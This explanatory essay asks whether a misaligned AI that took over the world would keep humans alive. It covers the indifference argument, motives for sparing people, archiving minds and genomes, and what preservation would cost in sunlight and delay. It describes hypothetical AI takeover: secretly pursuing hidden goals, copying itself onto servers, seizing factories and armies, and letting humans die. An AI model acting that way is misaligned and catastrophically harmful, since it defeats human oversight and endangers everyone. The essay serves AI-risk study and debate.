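# Would an AI that took over keep humans alive?

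## What is the question, and why might losing control not mean extinction?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize effectively all power from humans, against the wishes of the people who built them. A takeover might not lead to human extinction, although writers on AI safety often mention the two together as if it would. People can lose all control over their future and still survive, as the inhabitants of conquered countries mostly have. Whether humans would survive an AI takeover depends on how many resources the AI would need to keep them alive and whether it would have any reason to do so.

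### Terms

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its developers intended and acts on those goals against their wishes. For example, it might understand what its developers want but secretly work toward something else. An AI that recommends the wrong dose because it misread a chart has made a mistake, but this doesn't make it misaligned.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). In his definition, misaligned AIs that no human group controls seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation, without buying it from humans in deals they honour. An AI that grew very rich by paying people for their factories and honouring the contracts would not have taken over. Here, "the dominant AI" means the AI or group of AIs that holds the power after a takeover.

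Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. A takeover would cause this suddenly, but it could also happen slowly. In an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects that humanity could "be completely disempowered and go extinct", either quickly or gradually, but these two outcomes need separate arguments.

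Extinction is the death of every human. A team from the research institute RAND used an equally strict definition. One member wrote in Scientific American that they counted only "a complete wipeout of our species", not collapse or catastrophe. The team asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. The definition is harder to apply to people who are neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. Greenblatt counts someone as dead if the AI rewires their brain into a very different person without their informed consent, but not if it copies their brain into software (uploading) and they agree to this or would agree on reflection. The rest of this section uses "dead" in its ordinary sense, which includes a person who exists only as stored data.

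An example shows how misalignment, takeover, loss of control and extinction differ. Suppose a company trains an AI to design computer chips, and the training gives it the goal of getting as much computing hardware as it can, whatever its owners say. That AI is misaligned. It copies itself onto servers around the world and gains control of factories, power stations and armies until no government can dislodge it, which is a takeover. Humans can no longer change what happens to the planet, so they have permanently lost control. But the AI builds outside New Zealand and makes sure that the islands keep their air and sunlight. The five million or so people there go on farming and having children for centuries, so humanity is not extinct, even though it has lost nearly everything.

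### The argument from indifference

Why would an AI not simply do that, or go off and leave everyone in peace? The standard answer needs no malice on the AI's part. It runs in steps:

1. A highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. Being clever does not make it kind.
2. Almost any goal goes better with more energy, matter and computing power.
3. Nobody can stop a dominant AI from taking what it likes, including the sunlight, air and land that people live on.
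4. If the AI has no concern for people, nothing on its side of the ledger counts against taking these things.
5. So it takes them, and people die as a by-product.

The first two steps are called the "orthogonality thesis" and "instrumental convergence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, once asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of the two he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first thesis too full of jargon to judge. Yudkowsky's best-known version of the argument appears in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008): "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..."

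Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and later co-author, answers the obvious objections in a post on the forum LessWrong, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that an indifferent AI would harvest Earth's living things as well as mining asteroids, even though Earth holds a tiny share of the universe's energy, because living things contain more energy than it takes to collect them. Even if the AI left them alone, it would probably build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures most of the Sun's light, and Earth would freeze. Soares adds that the AI might also prefer to remove people because, having built one superintelligence, they could build a rival.

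His imagined objector then points out that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares agrees, but says this is mainly because nobody can yet turn the parts of a cow into something more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell steeply once cars arrived, and those that remain are there because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, but the argument is about an AI that does not.

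None of this requires an AI that can take bodies apart atom by atom, which some readers of the post doubted any machine could do. Greenblatt reaches the same result through the rapid growth of AI-run industry on Earth and in space. Such growth might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for material, and it might eventually dismantle the planet. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied under Soares's post that a climate ruined by rapid industrial growth is a more important and more plausible danger than a darkened Sun.

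The number of AIs matters less than it might seem. One reader objected that Soares pictured a single AI running the world. Another answered that several AIs could divide everything among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations. It also doesn't help much if some of the AIs don't want to expand. Greenblatt points out that if several AIs share power and at least one wants to expand quickly, expansion goes ahead unless the others agree to prevent it or fight.

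### What the argument leaves open

The argument depends most on step 4. Soares said so explicitly, and grew tired of repeating it. After a long quarrel in the comments, he added a note to the top of the post saying that it explains why an AI "utterly indifferent" to humans would kill them. He agreed that the further claim that an AI would be indifferent needs its own defence, which he did not offer in the post.

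Christiano and Greenblatt largely accept the conditional. Greenblatt writes that all humans would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive, either their own or supplied from outside, to keep humans alive. But both men dispute the premise. They also think it has to hold almost perfectly for the conclusion to follow, because they guess that keeping people alive would use a billionth or less of the resources a dominant AI could eventually own. An AI that is 99.99 percent indifferent to humans might still use that much to keep them alive.

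Even an AI that was not indifferent to people might kill most of them to take power, or to keep it while its hold was still weak. It might also want to harm or remake them. In 2023, Christiano thought human extinction was more likely to come from war between rival AIs, each grabbing resources in a hurry, than from a single AI taking resources without caring about people.

### Three reasons to keep humans

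An AI that is not wholly indifferent, or that does not know whether it is, could have three sorts of reason to spare people.

An AI that took over may care slightly about the survival or wishes of existing humans, but only enough to spend a tiny share of its resources on them. This weak preference might be left over from training, or come from the human writing that AI models learn from. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a little, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

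An AI might keep humans alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt's examples include aliens the AI meets later, who would reward it if humans were still living, and acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. The AI could then spare humans without caring about them, as long as it believed that someone else did and would reward it.

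Or the AI may be unsure of its goals. If it does not yet know what it will want, it has a reason to avoid destroying what it cannot restore. Similarly, people clearing a dead relative's house tend to keep a box of letters if they cannot tell whether they will ever care about it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open, beyond the value of the thing itself, option value.

An AI could be unsure of its own goals because engineers don't write goals into today's AI models as lines of code. They adjust billions of internal numbers, over many rounds, until the system behaves as they want. Whatever goals it ends up with are implicit in those numbers, and neither the engineers nor the AI can identify them just by inspecting the numbers.

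*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, describes an imaginary AI assistant that begins to question its goals. After sorting some product reviews, the assistant asks itself what the sorting was for. It was to evaluate a product, because a user asked. The assistant then asks why it does what users ask. It has no further instruction to consult, only its own habits, which fit several possible goals. Its goal might be to follow instructions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless in the way its makers meant. Harmlessness might outrank everything else and oblige it to force people to be safe. Or its habits might amount to many goals for many situations, which it would now have to combine somehow.

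In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the AI company Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that imperfect training could leave a model with "harmful values or mistaken views". They also list a model's limited knowledge of itself as a source of unsafe behaviour. The *AI Goals Forecast*, from the forecasting project AI 2027, describes a related possibility, that an AI might care about different things in different circumstances. No AI has held all the power in the world during training, so an AI like that could take over without knowing which of its goals would then apply.

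The doubt might not last. The LessWrong essay also raises the possibility that an AI that thinks hard about its goals will settle on an answer and then guard it against change. If it settled before the takeover, it would have no open question left to protect when it had to decide about humans. The essay reports finding no experiment, as of September 2025, that directly tested what models conclude when they reason about their goals at length.

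### The debate from 1970 to 2026

The idea that humans might survive losing control to computers goes back at least to 1970, when Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that once computers had control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes the remark and objects to the prospect, because a pet with a kind owner is still at the owner's mercy and therefore unfree. Both Minsky and Sparrow assume that humans could survive.

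Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms suggested the opposite, and it shaped the discussion for years. The detailed exchanges came between 2022 and 2024, mostly on LessWrong, where Soares argued that neither decision theory (the study of rational choice) nor luck would save people, and Christiano, Greenblatt and others disagreed. One reader commented under Soares's 2023 post that he was startled to learn that extinction was not the consensus forecast. He no longer knew whether "P(doom)", the common shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, meant the chance of a misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of generally bad outcomes. By September 2024, LessWrong users were debating whether AIs might be "slightly nice".

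In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Briefly's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone* summarises its thesis as the claim that superhuman AI will almost certainly lead to human extinction. Greenblatt's notes appeared during the debate over the book. He had begun them to persuade someone who thought the deaths less likely than he did, but they also served as a reply to the book's title, since he called it implausible that a takeover would make everyone's death overwhelmingly likely. He added that the disagreement should change few decisions, because a takeover would be a disaster either way. But a critic of Soares had already given a reason to care about it. Most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up controlling distant galaxies, so a warning that "everyone dies" should be accurate.

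A year later the subject reached the general public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase that could include humans surviving without power. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some experts use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or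 the loss of control over society.

Christiano distinguished losing control from extinction. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the day after Coxon resigned, Christiano (2026) wrote that without more robust alignment he expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently. He was less definite about what would follow, writing that "most people could die." Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano spoke in Toronto on 10 November, where he suggested that AI may try to take over within three years and told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

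## What could an AI keep, from living people to stored genomes?

A dominant AI with some reason to keep humans would have to decide what to keep. It could leave Earth and its eight billion people alone. It could also keep a few thousand people in a habitat, run copies of their minds as software, or store only brain scans, frozen cells and books. Greenblatt ranks three of these options by the resources they would need. Keeping Earth livable would need the most, keeping living humans in a shelter would need less, and running minds as software would need the least. The options that need fewer resources also preserve less, and most of them would give the AI no benefit until it had built new technology.

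### Living people

Leaving Earth livable preserves the most and requires no new inventions. Families, languages and cities would continue, as would the soils, forests and microbes that people depend on, which nobody has fully listed. The only people permanently lost would be those who died in the takeover.

An AI that cared very little might not go that far. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and still keep humans alive in a shelter. That would kill almost all other life on Earth, except what the AI took inside or stored. The shelter would also have to work for centuries. An AI that could build a Dyson swarm could presumably manage that, but humans are not yet good at building sealed habitats. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a three-acre glasshouse in Arizona, to live for two years on what grew there. Over sixteen months the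 oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, largely because soil microbes used it up, and the managers had to pump more in.

The shelter need not hold everyone, so the AI might ask how few people would be enough.

### The smallest population that could last

A "minimum viable population" is the smallest group with a given chance of surviving for a given time. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* uses a typical standard, a 99 percent chance of surviving for 100 years. Most estimates for humans come from people planning starships, whose crews would have no contact with other humans for centuries. *World ships* (2020), a review of these plans, compares estimates from about 100 to 44,000 founders.

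The highest figures come from population genetics. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, Smith (2014) started from the sizes below which wild animal populations do not normally fall, and from the roughly 10,000 people in a typical human breeding population. He then calculated how many people would have to set out on the voyage for about that many healthy people to arrive after five generations, allowing for inbreeding, the chance loss of gene variants and at least one severe catastrophe. His answer was 14,000 to 44,000, and he recommended 40,000 to be safe.

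The lowest figures for the number of founders needed come from simulations that follow each person separately. In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage. Each year the program randomly picks who dies, pairs up men and women of the permitted ages, checks for infertility and close kinship, and adds any babies. In year 2500 a plague kills 30 percent of the crew. They ran each voyage 100 times and found that 98 founders were enough for every run to succeed. With 25 couples and a complete ban on inbreeding, about half the voyages ended in extinction. They call 98 a lower limit because the program ignores mutation, natural selection and the random drift of gene variants.

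The birth rules in these simulations mattered more than the number of founders. When Marin and Beluffi fixed the quota at about two children per woman, all born when she was between 35 and 40, even a crew of 14,000 died out after some 1,300 years. They then let women average three children while the ship had room, stopped new pregnancies when it was nearly full, and allowed births from a slightly younger age. Under those rules, a population founded by 150 people survived the whole voyage. An AI running a human reserve could impose such rules, or it could provide more room and let people decide for themselves.

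A group's survival also depends on luck. *World ships* describes another simulation, in which several separate settlements each began with 1,000 people and could grow to almost 6,000. Within 210 years one had collapsed, because a random disaster left the survivors with too few partners of the right age and sex. A cautious AI would therefore keep several separate groups.

Some studies report smaller minimum populations, but they use weaker criteria for survival. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) arrives at 22 settlers, but only for a colony to stay above ten people for 28 years, about one generation. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, which simulates the end of the Neanderthals, finds that inbreeding and bad luck threatened a population of 50 but rarely one of 100 or more. The world's rarest gibbons, at Bawangling in China, are a real example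 of a very small primate population. *Assessing the information‐content of messy data to reconstruct population recovery dynamics* models how they could have grown from perhaps seven to ten animals in 1978 to 21 about a decade later.

An AI could keep enough people to save the species and still let almost everyone die. If it kept 40,000 humans, it would prevent extinction but spare only five people in every million. Growing at 2 percent a year, the population could return to eight billion in a little over 600 years, but most of the world's languages, crafts and family lines would be gone.

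### Minds as data

An upload could keep a person's memories, skills and character without a body that needs air and food. The AI could run the upload in a simulated world, or perhaps build it a body later. A stored brain scan would hold the same information without being run. Philosophers disagree about whether either would be the same person, but an accurate upload would record someone's mind far better than anything humans can make now.

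A digital copy of a person would have to work as the original brain did. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces what causes behaviour inside the brain, and a simulation if it merely produces the same behaviour (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). For example, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there wasn't one.

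*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on LessWrong, divides the work into scanning a brain and making the scan run. Scanning is further along. The largest brain map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the fly.

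The best map of human brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) maps tissue that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The sample contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the connections between neurons. Software traced the neurons, but people have to correct its mistakes, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that they had finished correcting only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

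*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping one neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion.

Even a perfect wiring diagram would not be enough to run a mind. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Forty years later, researchers are still trying to emulate the worm, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* presents it as a proof of concept for larger brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best worm models reproduce some basic behaviours. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute thinks data on the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal's activity as it behaves are also necessary.

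Only a living brain can supply the second kind of data, recordings of its neurons at work. Mapping the wiring destroys the brain, because technicians must fix it with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. If an AI killed everyone and scanned their brains afterwards, it would have the wiring but no recordings. It would have to infer how each neuron behaved from its structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. Recording the brains first would also be hard. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have never recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and expect physical limits to make doing so extremely difficult in mammals.

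Scientists at the Allen Institute expect in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that human emulation will eventually be achieved, probably in a few decades. Their forecast is for human researchers, and a superintelligence might need much less time.

### How large would the archives be?

A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each is one of four possible letters and takes two bits to store, so a genome takes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Most cells carry two versions, one from each parent, so a full record would take about 1.5 gigabytes. Any two people's genomes are nearly identical, so an archive could be made far smaller by storing one genome in full and only the differences for everyone else. The table below uses the simple figure of 750 megabytes.

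Brain scans are vastly larger. The Harvard and Google map takes up 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a whole one at that resolution would need roughly 1.7 zettabytes, or 1.7 million petabytes. Other sources give similar totals:

- Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes the sample as one-millionth of a brain, which would imply 1.4 zettabytes.
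- The New York Times (2025) reported that a cubic millimetre of mouse brain took 1.6 petabytes, which would imply 1.9 zettabytes for a human.
- Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes.

The true figure could therefore be nearly twice 1.7 zettabytes, but it is unlikely to be ten times as much.

Most of that data consists of pictures of tissue. The AI could compress them, and Zanichelli and colleagues report methods that reduce storage by a factor of up to 128. The AI could also discard the pictures and keep a list of connections, which Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, estimates would need about 4 to 20 petabytes. He assumes 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and halves the product because two neurons share each synapse. Recording which neurons a synapse joins takes at least 9 bytes, and adding its position and size raises this to as much as 46.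 The list leaves out the chemistry that helps determine how strongly each synapse acts.

DNA can store other data besides genomes, and it is extremely compact. In *Probing the physical limits of reliable DNA data retrieval*, Organick, Chen and colleagues (2020) recovered files stored at a density of about 17 exabytes per gram (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). The theoretical limit is 455 exabytes per gram, according to Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Computational Frameworks, System-Level Platforms, and Emerging Trends in DNA Data Storage*, because a gram of single-stranded DNA contains about 1.8 × 10²¹ letters and each can store two bits.

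| What the archive holds | One person | Eight billion people | Mass at 17 exabytes per gram | Mass at the theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 750 megabytes | 6 exabytes | 0.35 grams | 0.013 grams |
| List of synapses | 4–20 petabytes | 31–160 million exabytes | 2–9 tonnes | 70–350 kilograms |
| Brain scan, compressed 128 times | 13 exabytes | 110 billion exabytes | 6,300 tonnes | 230 tonnes |
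| Raw brain scan | 1.7 zettabytes | 14 trillion exabytes | 800,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |

If the data were stored as DNA, every living person's genome would fit in a thimble. Raw scans of their brains would take about 100 grams of DNA per person, which adds up to the weight of about eight large aircraft carriers. That is very little material for an AI that is mining asteroids.

Today's DNA archives are tiny by comparison. Luo and colleagues describe one that held 35 files, a little over 200 megabytes in total, and its makers recovered them all without errors. Stored DNA also decays. Short strands have an estimated half-life of about 38,000 years under particular conditions, so the AI would have to copy the archive from time to time.

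Scanning would be a bigger problem than storage. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger, so imaging one at that speed would take 240,000 microscopes one year. Researchers are developing faster methods, and Nowinski thinks powerful X-rays could cut the time for one human brain to a few years or less, though so far they have not shown individual synapses across a whole brain. Even so, an AI would first need to build an enormous scanning industry if it wanted to scan eight billion people before its factories made Earth unlivable.

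An AI could avoid rushing the scans by chemically fixing the brains, which would preserve them for scanning later. Eight billion brains weigh about 10 million tonnes, more than ten times as much as the raw scans would if stored in DNA. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest that an AI interested in its own history might keep human brains "in amber", or a digital record of how people's atoms used to be arranged, and occasionally run an emulation, though they do not think people should find this comforting.

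### Frozen cells and genomes

An AI could restore the human species from frozen cells and genomes, but it could not bring back the people who were alive before. Someone grown from a dead woman's cells would be like an identical twin born later, with none of her memories.

Of the things an AI could store, frozen embryos need the least new technology to produce a living person. In 2025 a healthy baby was born in the United States from an embryo that had been frozen for about 30 years, though a woman had to carry the pregnancy. Cloning from ordinary frozen cells has worked in several animals, but it needs an egg as well as a womb. When American conservationists cloned a black-footed ferret in 2020 from cells frozen in 1988, a domestic ferret provided the egg and carried the pregnancy.

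If every human were dead, the AI would have to grow new ones without a mother. In 2017 doctors in Philadelphia kept very premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of artificial amniotic fluid, but nobody has grown a human from embryo to birth outside a body. An AI that had kept genomes only as computer files would also have to make the DNA and put it into a cell that could use it. The biologist Craig Venter's team did this in 2010 for a bacterium with a genome of about a million letters. The human genome is about 3,000 times longer, and Venter's team still needed a living cell to put theirs into.

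The "dire wolf" shows how much can separate a genome from a living species. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back this large predator, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull. They edited cells from a living grey wolf rather than building an animal from that DNA. They made 20 edits across 14 genes, cloned the edited cells using dog eggs, and had dogs carry the pups. Fifteen of the edits copied dire wolf variants, and the other five used variants already found in dogs or grey wolves. Colossal estimates that dire wolves and grey wolves share about 99.5 percent of their DNA, which would leave roughly 12 million differences. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, later described the three pups as grey wolves with 20 edits.

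An AI that prepared properly could store complete human genomes, living cells and detailed records of pregnancy, which is far better material than Colossal started with. But Colossal had grey wolves and dogs to supply the cells, eggs and wombs. Humans have no relative nearly that close. Our nearest relatives, chimpanzees, have been evolving separately from us for several million years.

The first new humans would also need someone to raise them. Children learn to speak, behave and trust others from the people around them, but these children would have only machines. The AI could play them recordings of human parents or build convincing imitations of parents. The children might grow up healthy, but nobody would know how closely they resembled earlier humans.

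### Books and recordings

Text, film and music would take the fewest resources to keep. Google once counted about 130 million different books. As plain text, at roughly a megabyte each, they would fit in about eight millionths of a gram of DNA. An AI trained on human writing would already have absorbed much of this text.

Culture alone, though, cannot restore a single human, because it contains neither a body nor a mind. A superintelligence could use it to build characters who talked like Jane Austen or like somebody's grandmother, but they would be simulations in the sense Zanichelli and colleagues describe, with invented details wherever the records had gaps. Books do much more when there are people to read them. Hebrew had not been an everyday spoken language for well over a thousand years when Jewish settlers in Palestine began raising children in it in the 1880s. The settlers had a huge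 written literature to draw on, but they also already knew how to talk to a child.

### Which gaps could a superintelligence close?

Some of these gaps seem to exist because people do not yet know how to build cells from scratch, artificial wombs or faster microscopes, or how to check brain maps cheaply. The Wellcome Trust expected checking the map of one mouse brain to cost up to $21 billion, but Zanichelli and colleagues say better AI has since cut that to about the cost of taking the images. If a superintelligence could do decades of human research in months, it would soon close these gaps.

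An AI could not recover information that no longer exists anywhere. Colossal could read some of the dire wolf's DNA, but even a superintelligence could not find out what a particular dire wolf learned from its mother. If a person's brain has decayed and she left no other trace, her memories are gone too. A superintelligence could make better guesses about them than anyone else, perhaps excellent ones, but it would have nothing to check them against.

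Some facts fall between these two cases because the AI might be able to work them out from others. It might learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, in which case a scan of a dead brain could be enough. But it would need living brains to learn this and to test its predictions. An AI that had already killed everyone could practise on mice or on humans grown from frozen cells, but it could not compare a restored person with the original.

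An AI that kept a living population could wait to archive it until it knew what a good archive had to contain. Individual people would die in the meantime, and keeping their descendants would not preserve them, but the AI could prevent much of that loss by scanning each person near death. An AI that kept only an archive might never get the people back if it had failed to record something it later needed.

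## How much would keeping humans alive cost a dominant AI?

Living people preserve more than any archive, but they need light, food and somewhere to live, and the AI might have to slow its own growth to provide these. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate roughly most of what the AI would give up. Estimating the time it would lose by keeping Earth livable, which is probably its largest loss, takes some guesswork.

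### Sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance, *d*, its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius. With *R* at 6,370 kilometres and *d* at 150 million kilometres, Earth's share of the light is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm but let this light through would give up that share of its energy.

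In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault had $170 billion, so his equivalent of Earth's sunlight is $77, and he does not send $77 to whoever asks. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion gifts, and any particular cause would probably get nothing. Yudkowsky was answering enthusiasts for fast AI development who argued that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He replied that an AI would still gain a little by taking Earth's light along with the rest.

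The comparison with Arnault does not show that an AI would refuse. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, and Yudkowsky agrees that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to. An AI with even a faint interest in humans could easily give them half a billionth of its resources, though one with no interest would not.

Humans could pay for their sunlight only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but Ricardo's argument assumes that both countries go on existing. Trade did not save the horses that cars replaced, because their work was no longer worth the hay they ate.

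This assumes that the AI wants all the sunlight it can get. One that needed only a few gigawatts would lose nothing by leaving Earth alone. Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to want more, because companies train their models to solve ever harder problems, which rewards persistence. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to work for it.

### Feeding eight billion people

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 1/220,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and two quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

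People also have to grow their food, and farming wastes most of the light. Crops turn perhaps 1 percent of it into plant matter, much of which nobody can eat, and fields lie bare for part of the year. If only 0.1 percent of the sunlight ends up as food that people eat, each person would need 100 kilowatts of sunlight, which is what falls on about 500 square metres of ground, or two tennis courts. Everyone together would need 800 terawatts (800 trillion watts), which is half a percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth and about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

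Farming today is less efficient. The world has nearly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, plus pasture. According to *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium*, people take about 40 percent of all plant growth on land, including grazing and firewood. The same paper puts all human fuel and power use at about 17 terawatts, which would add only 2 percent to the 800 terawatts for food.

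An AI could use greenhouses to feed everyone with about one two-hundredth of the light that a preserved Earth would need. The rest of Earth's sunlight keeps the oceans from freezing, drives the rain and grows the forests. A reserve of 40,000 people, the number Smith recommended for a starship, would need only one part in 100 million billion of the Sun's output.

### Burning the biosphere

Living things are also fuel. Soares recalled in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but warned that he had not done the calculation for years.

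All living matter contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to BioNumbers, a Harvard database that takes the figure from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018). Doubling the carbon gives the dry weight, a conversion also used in *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*. Dry plant matter releases about 18 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so burning the whole biosphere would yield roughly 2 × 10²² joules.

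Spread over the entire planet, the energy stored in the biosphere is 39 megajoules per square metre. Sunlight at ground level averages about 16 megajoules per square metre per day, so the biosphere holds about two and a half days' worth of sunlight. Most living matter is on land, and if all of it were, each square metre of land would hold about eight days' worth. A dense rainforest holds about a month's worth. The figure Soares remembered is about right for land but four times too high for the planet as a whole.

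The biosphere holds as much energy as people now use in 37 years. A Dyson swarm would collect that much in about 50 millionths of a second, but the biosphere's energy would be more useful to an AI that had not yet left Earth. Soares argues that even a small early boost could speed up the AI's research or its first space probes, letting it reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. Christiano, replying under the post, called the biosphere's energy "a rounding error" compared with the time the AI would lose by keeping Earth livable.

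### Delay

At first, nearly all the AI's factories would be on Earth. It could probably expand fastest by building as much there as possible, regardless of the damage to air and water, and then moving into space from that large base. An AI that wanted Earth to stay livable would have to stop building there sooner.

Heat is one limit on how much industry an AI could run on Earth without harming people. Nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Because this radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, 1 percent more heat makes the planet about 0.7°C warmer, ignoring knock-on effects such as melting ice. Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so 1 percent is 1,200 terawatts, or about 70 times what people use today. The AI's industry could use that much power without doing great harm through heat alone. If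 it then grew another hundredfold on Earth, it would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, and the average temperature would rise by more than 50°C.

The time the AI would lose by stopping early depends on how fast its industry grows. Suppose its industry doubles every two weeks, and protecting Earth leaves it with a quarter of the industry it would otherwise have had when it starts building in space. It needs two extra doublings to catch up, which take four weeks. If its industry doubles every day, the delay is only two days. These numbers are made up, but they show why people who expect faster growth also expect a shorter delay.

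Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano also thinks the delay from keeping Earth livable would be closer to a month than a year, though he says the answer is complicated and depends on how AI progress unfolds. He adds that MIRI's picture of much faster progress would suggest a delay of hours or days, but he finds that picture implausible. Neither gives a detailed calculation.

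A month matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because the universe is expanding. The space between distant galaxies is stretching faster and faster, so for each of them there is a last date on which a ship could leave and still arrive, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything leaving Earth now could reach at most about 20 billion galaxies, in a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year per year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is

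3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. A month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 trillionth |
| 1 month | 17 trillionths |
| 1 year | 200 trillionths |
| 5 years | 1 billionth |
| 1 million years | 0.02 percent |
| 100 million years | 2 percent |

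Slower ships would reach fewer galaxies, and at a tenth of the speed of light the AI could get only a thousandth as much matter. But Ord finds that the share lost to delay is almost the same at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light. His figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

Earth's sunlight hardly matters to an AI that means to settle all those galaxies. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at 10²¹ or more, so that sunlight is less than 10⁻³⁰ of their combined output. The AI would lose at least 10¹⁹ times as much by delaying a month. That loss would be a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars, which might seem large to an AI that counted stars rather than percentages.

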